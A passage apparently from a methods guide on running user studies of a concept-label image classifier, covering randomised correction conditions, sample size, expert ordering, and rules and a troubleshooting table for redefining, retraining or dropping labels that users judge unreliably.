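The main analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, even people who never make a correction. To test whether corrections themselves help, researchers can have the program switch on the correction buttons for a random half of each person's images in group 5. Comparing the two halves avoids the self-selection problem, because chance decides when a correction is possible.

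Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people per group to detect a small effect. Experts are harder to recruit, so each one can work under all five conditions, with different images in each. The unaided condition has to come first because experts will remember the definitions once they have seen them.

After the main task, participants in groups 4 and 5 see a few new sets of label scores and predict the model's answer. They need to see the actual scores because, in the sparrow study, the same combination of blue and grey boxes could lead to different answers depending on how strongly the model had detected each label.

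#### When to redefine or drop a label

Before the main test, a separate group of intended users judges each label on the main set of images, without seeing the model's output. A reasonable starting rule is to keep a label if they judge it correctly in at least 80% of the images where it is present and at least 80% of those where it is absent. High-stakes decisions need a higher threshold. If 80% of 100 independent judgments of each kind are correct, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so borderline labels need more data.

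| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree with each other | The definition is unclear | Rewrite it, add examples and test again |
| People agree with each other but not with the annotations | The label's name and its annotations describe different things, as with "crested head" | Rename the label, or annotate it again and retrain the detector |
| People are accurate but slow | The property is small or needs comparison | Enlarge the region on screen, or ask about it last |
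| People often can't tell in the sample of everyday images | The property is often hidden | Show "cannot tell" for those images, or choose another property |

If a label fails again after a new definition and clearer examples, the developer should drop it and retrain the class predictor without it. Hiding the label from the screen without retraining would leave the predictor using a score that nobody can check. If labels-only accuracy then falls too far, the developer should find a replacement label that separates the same classes and passes the same test.
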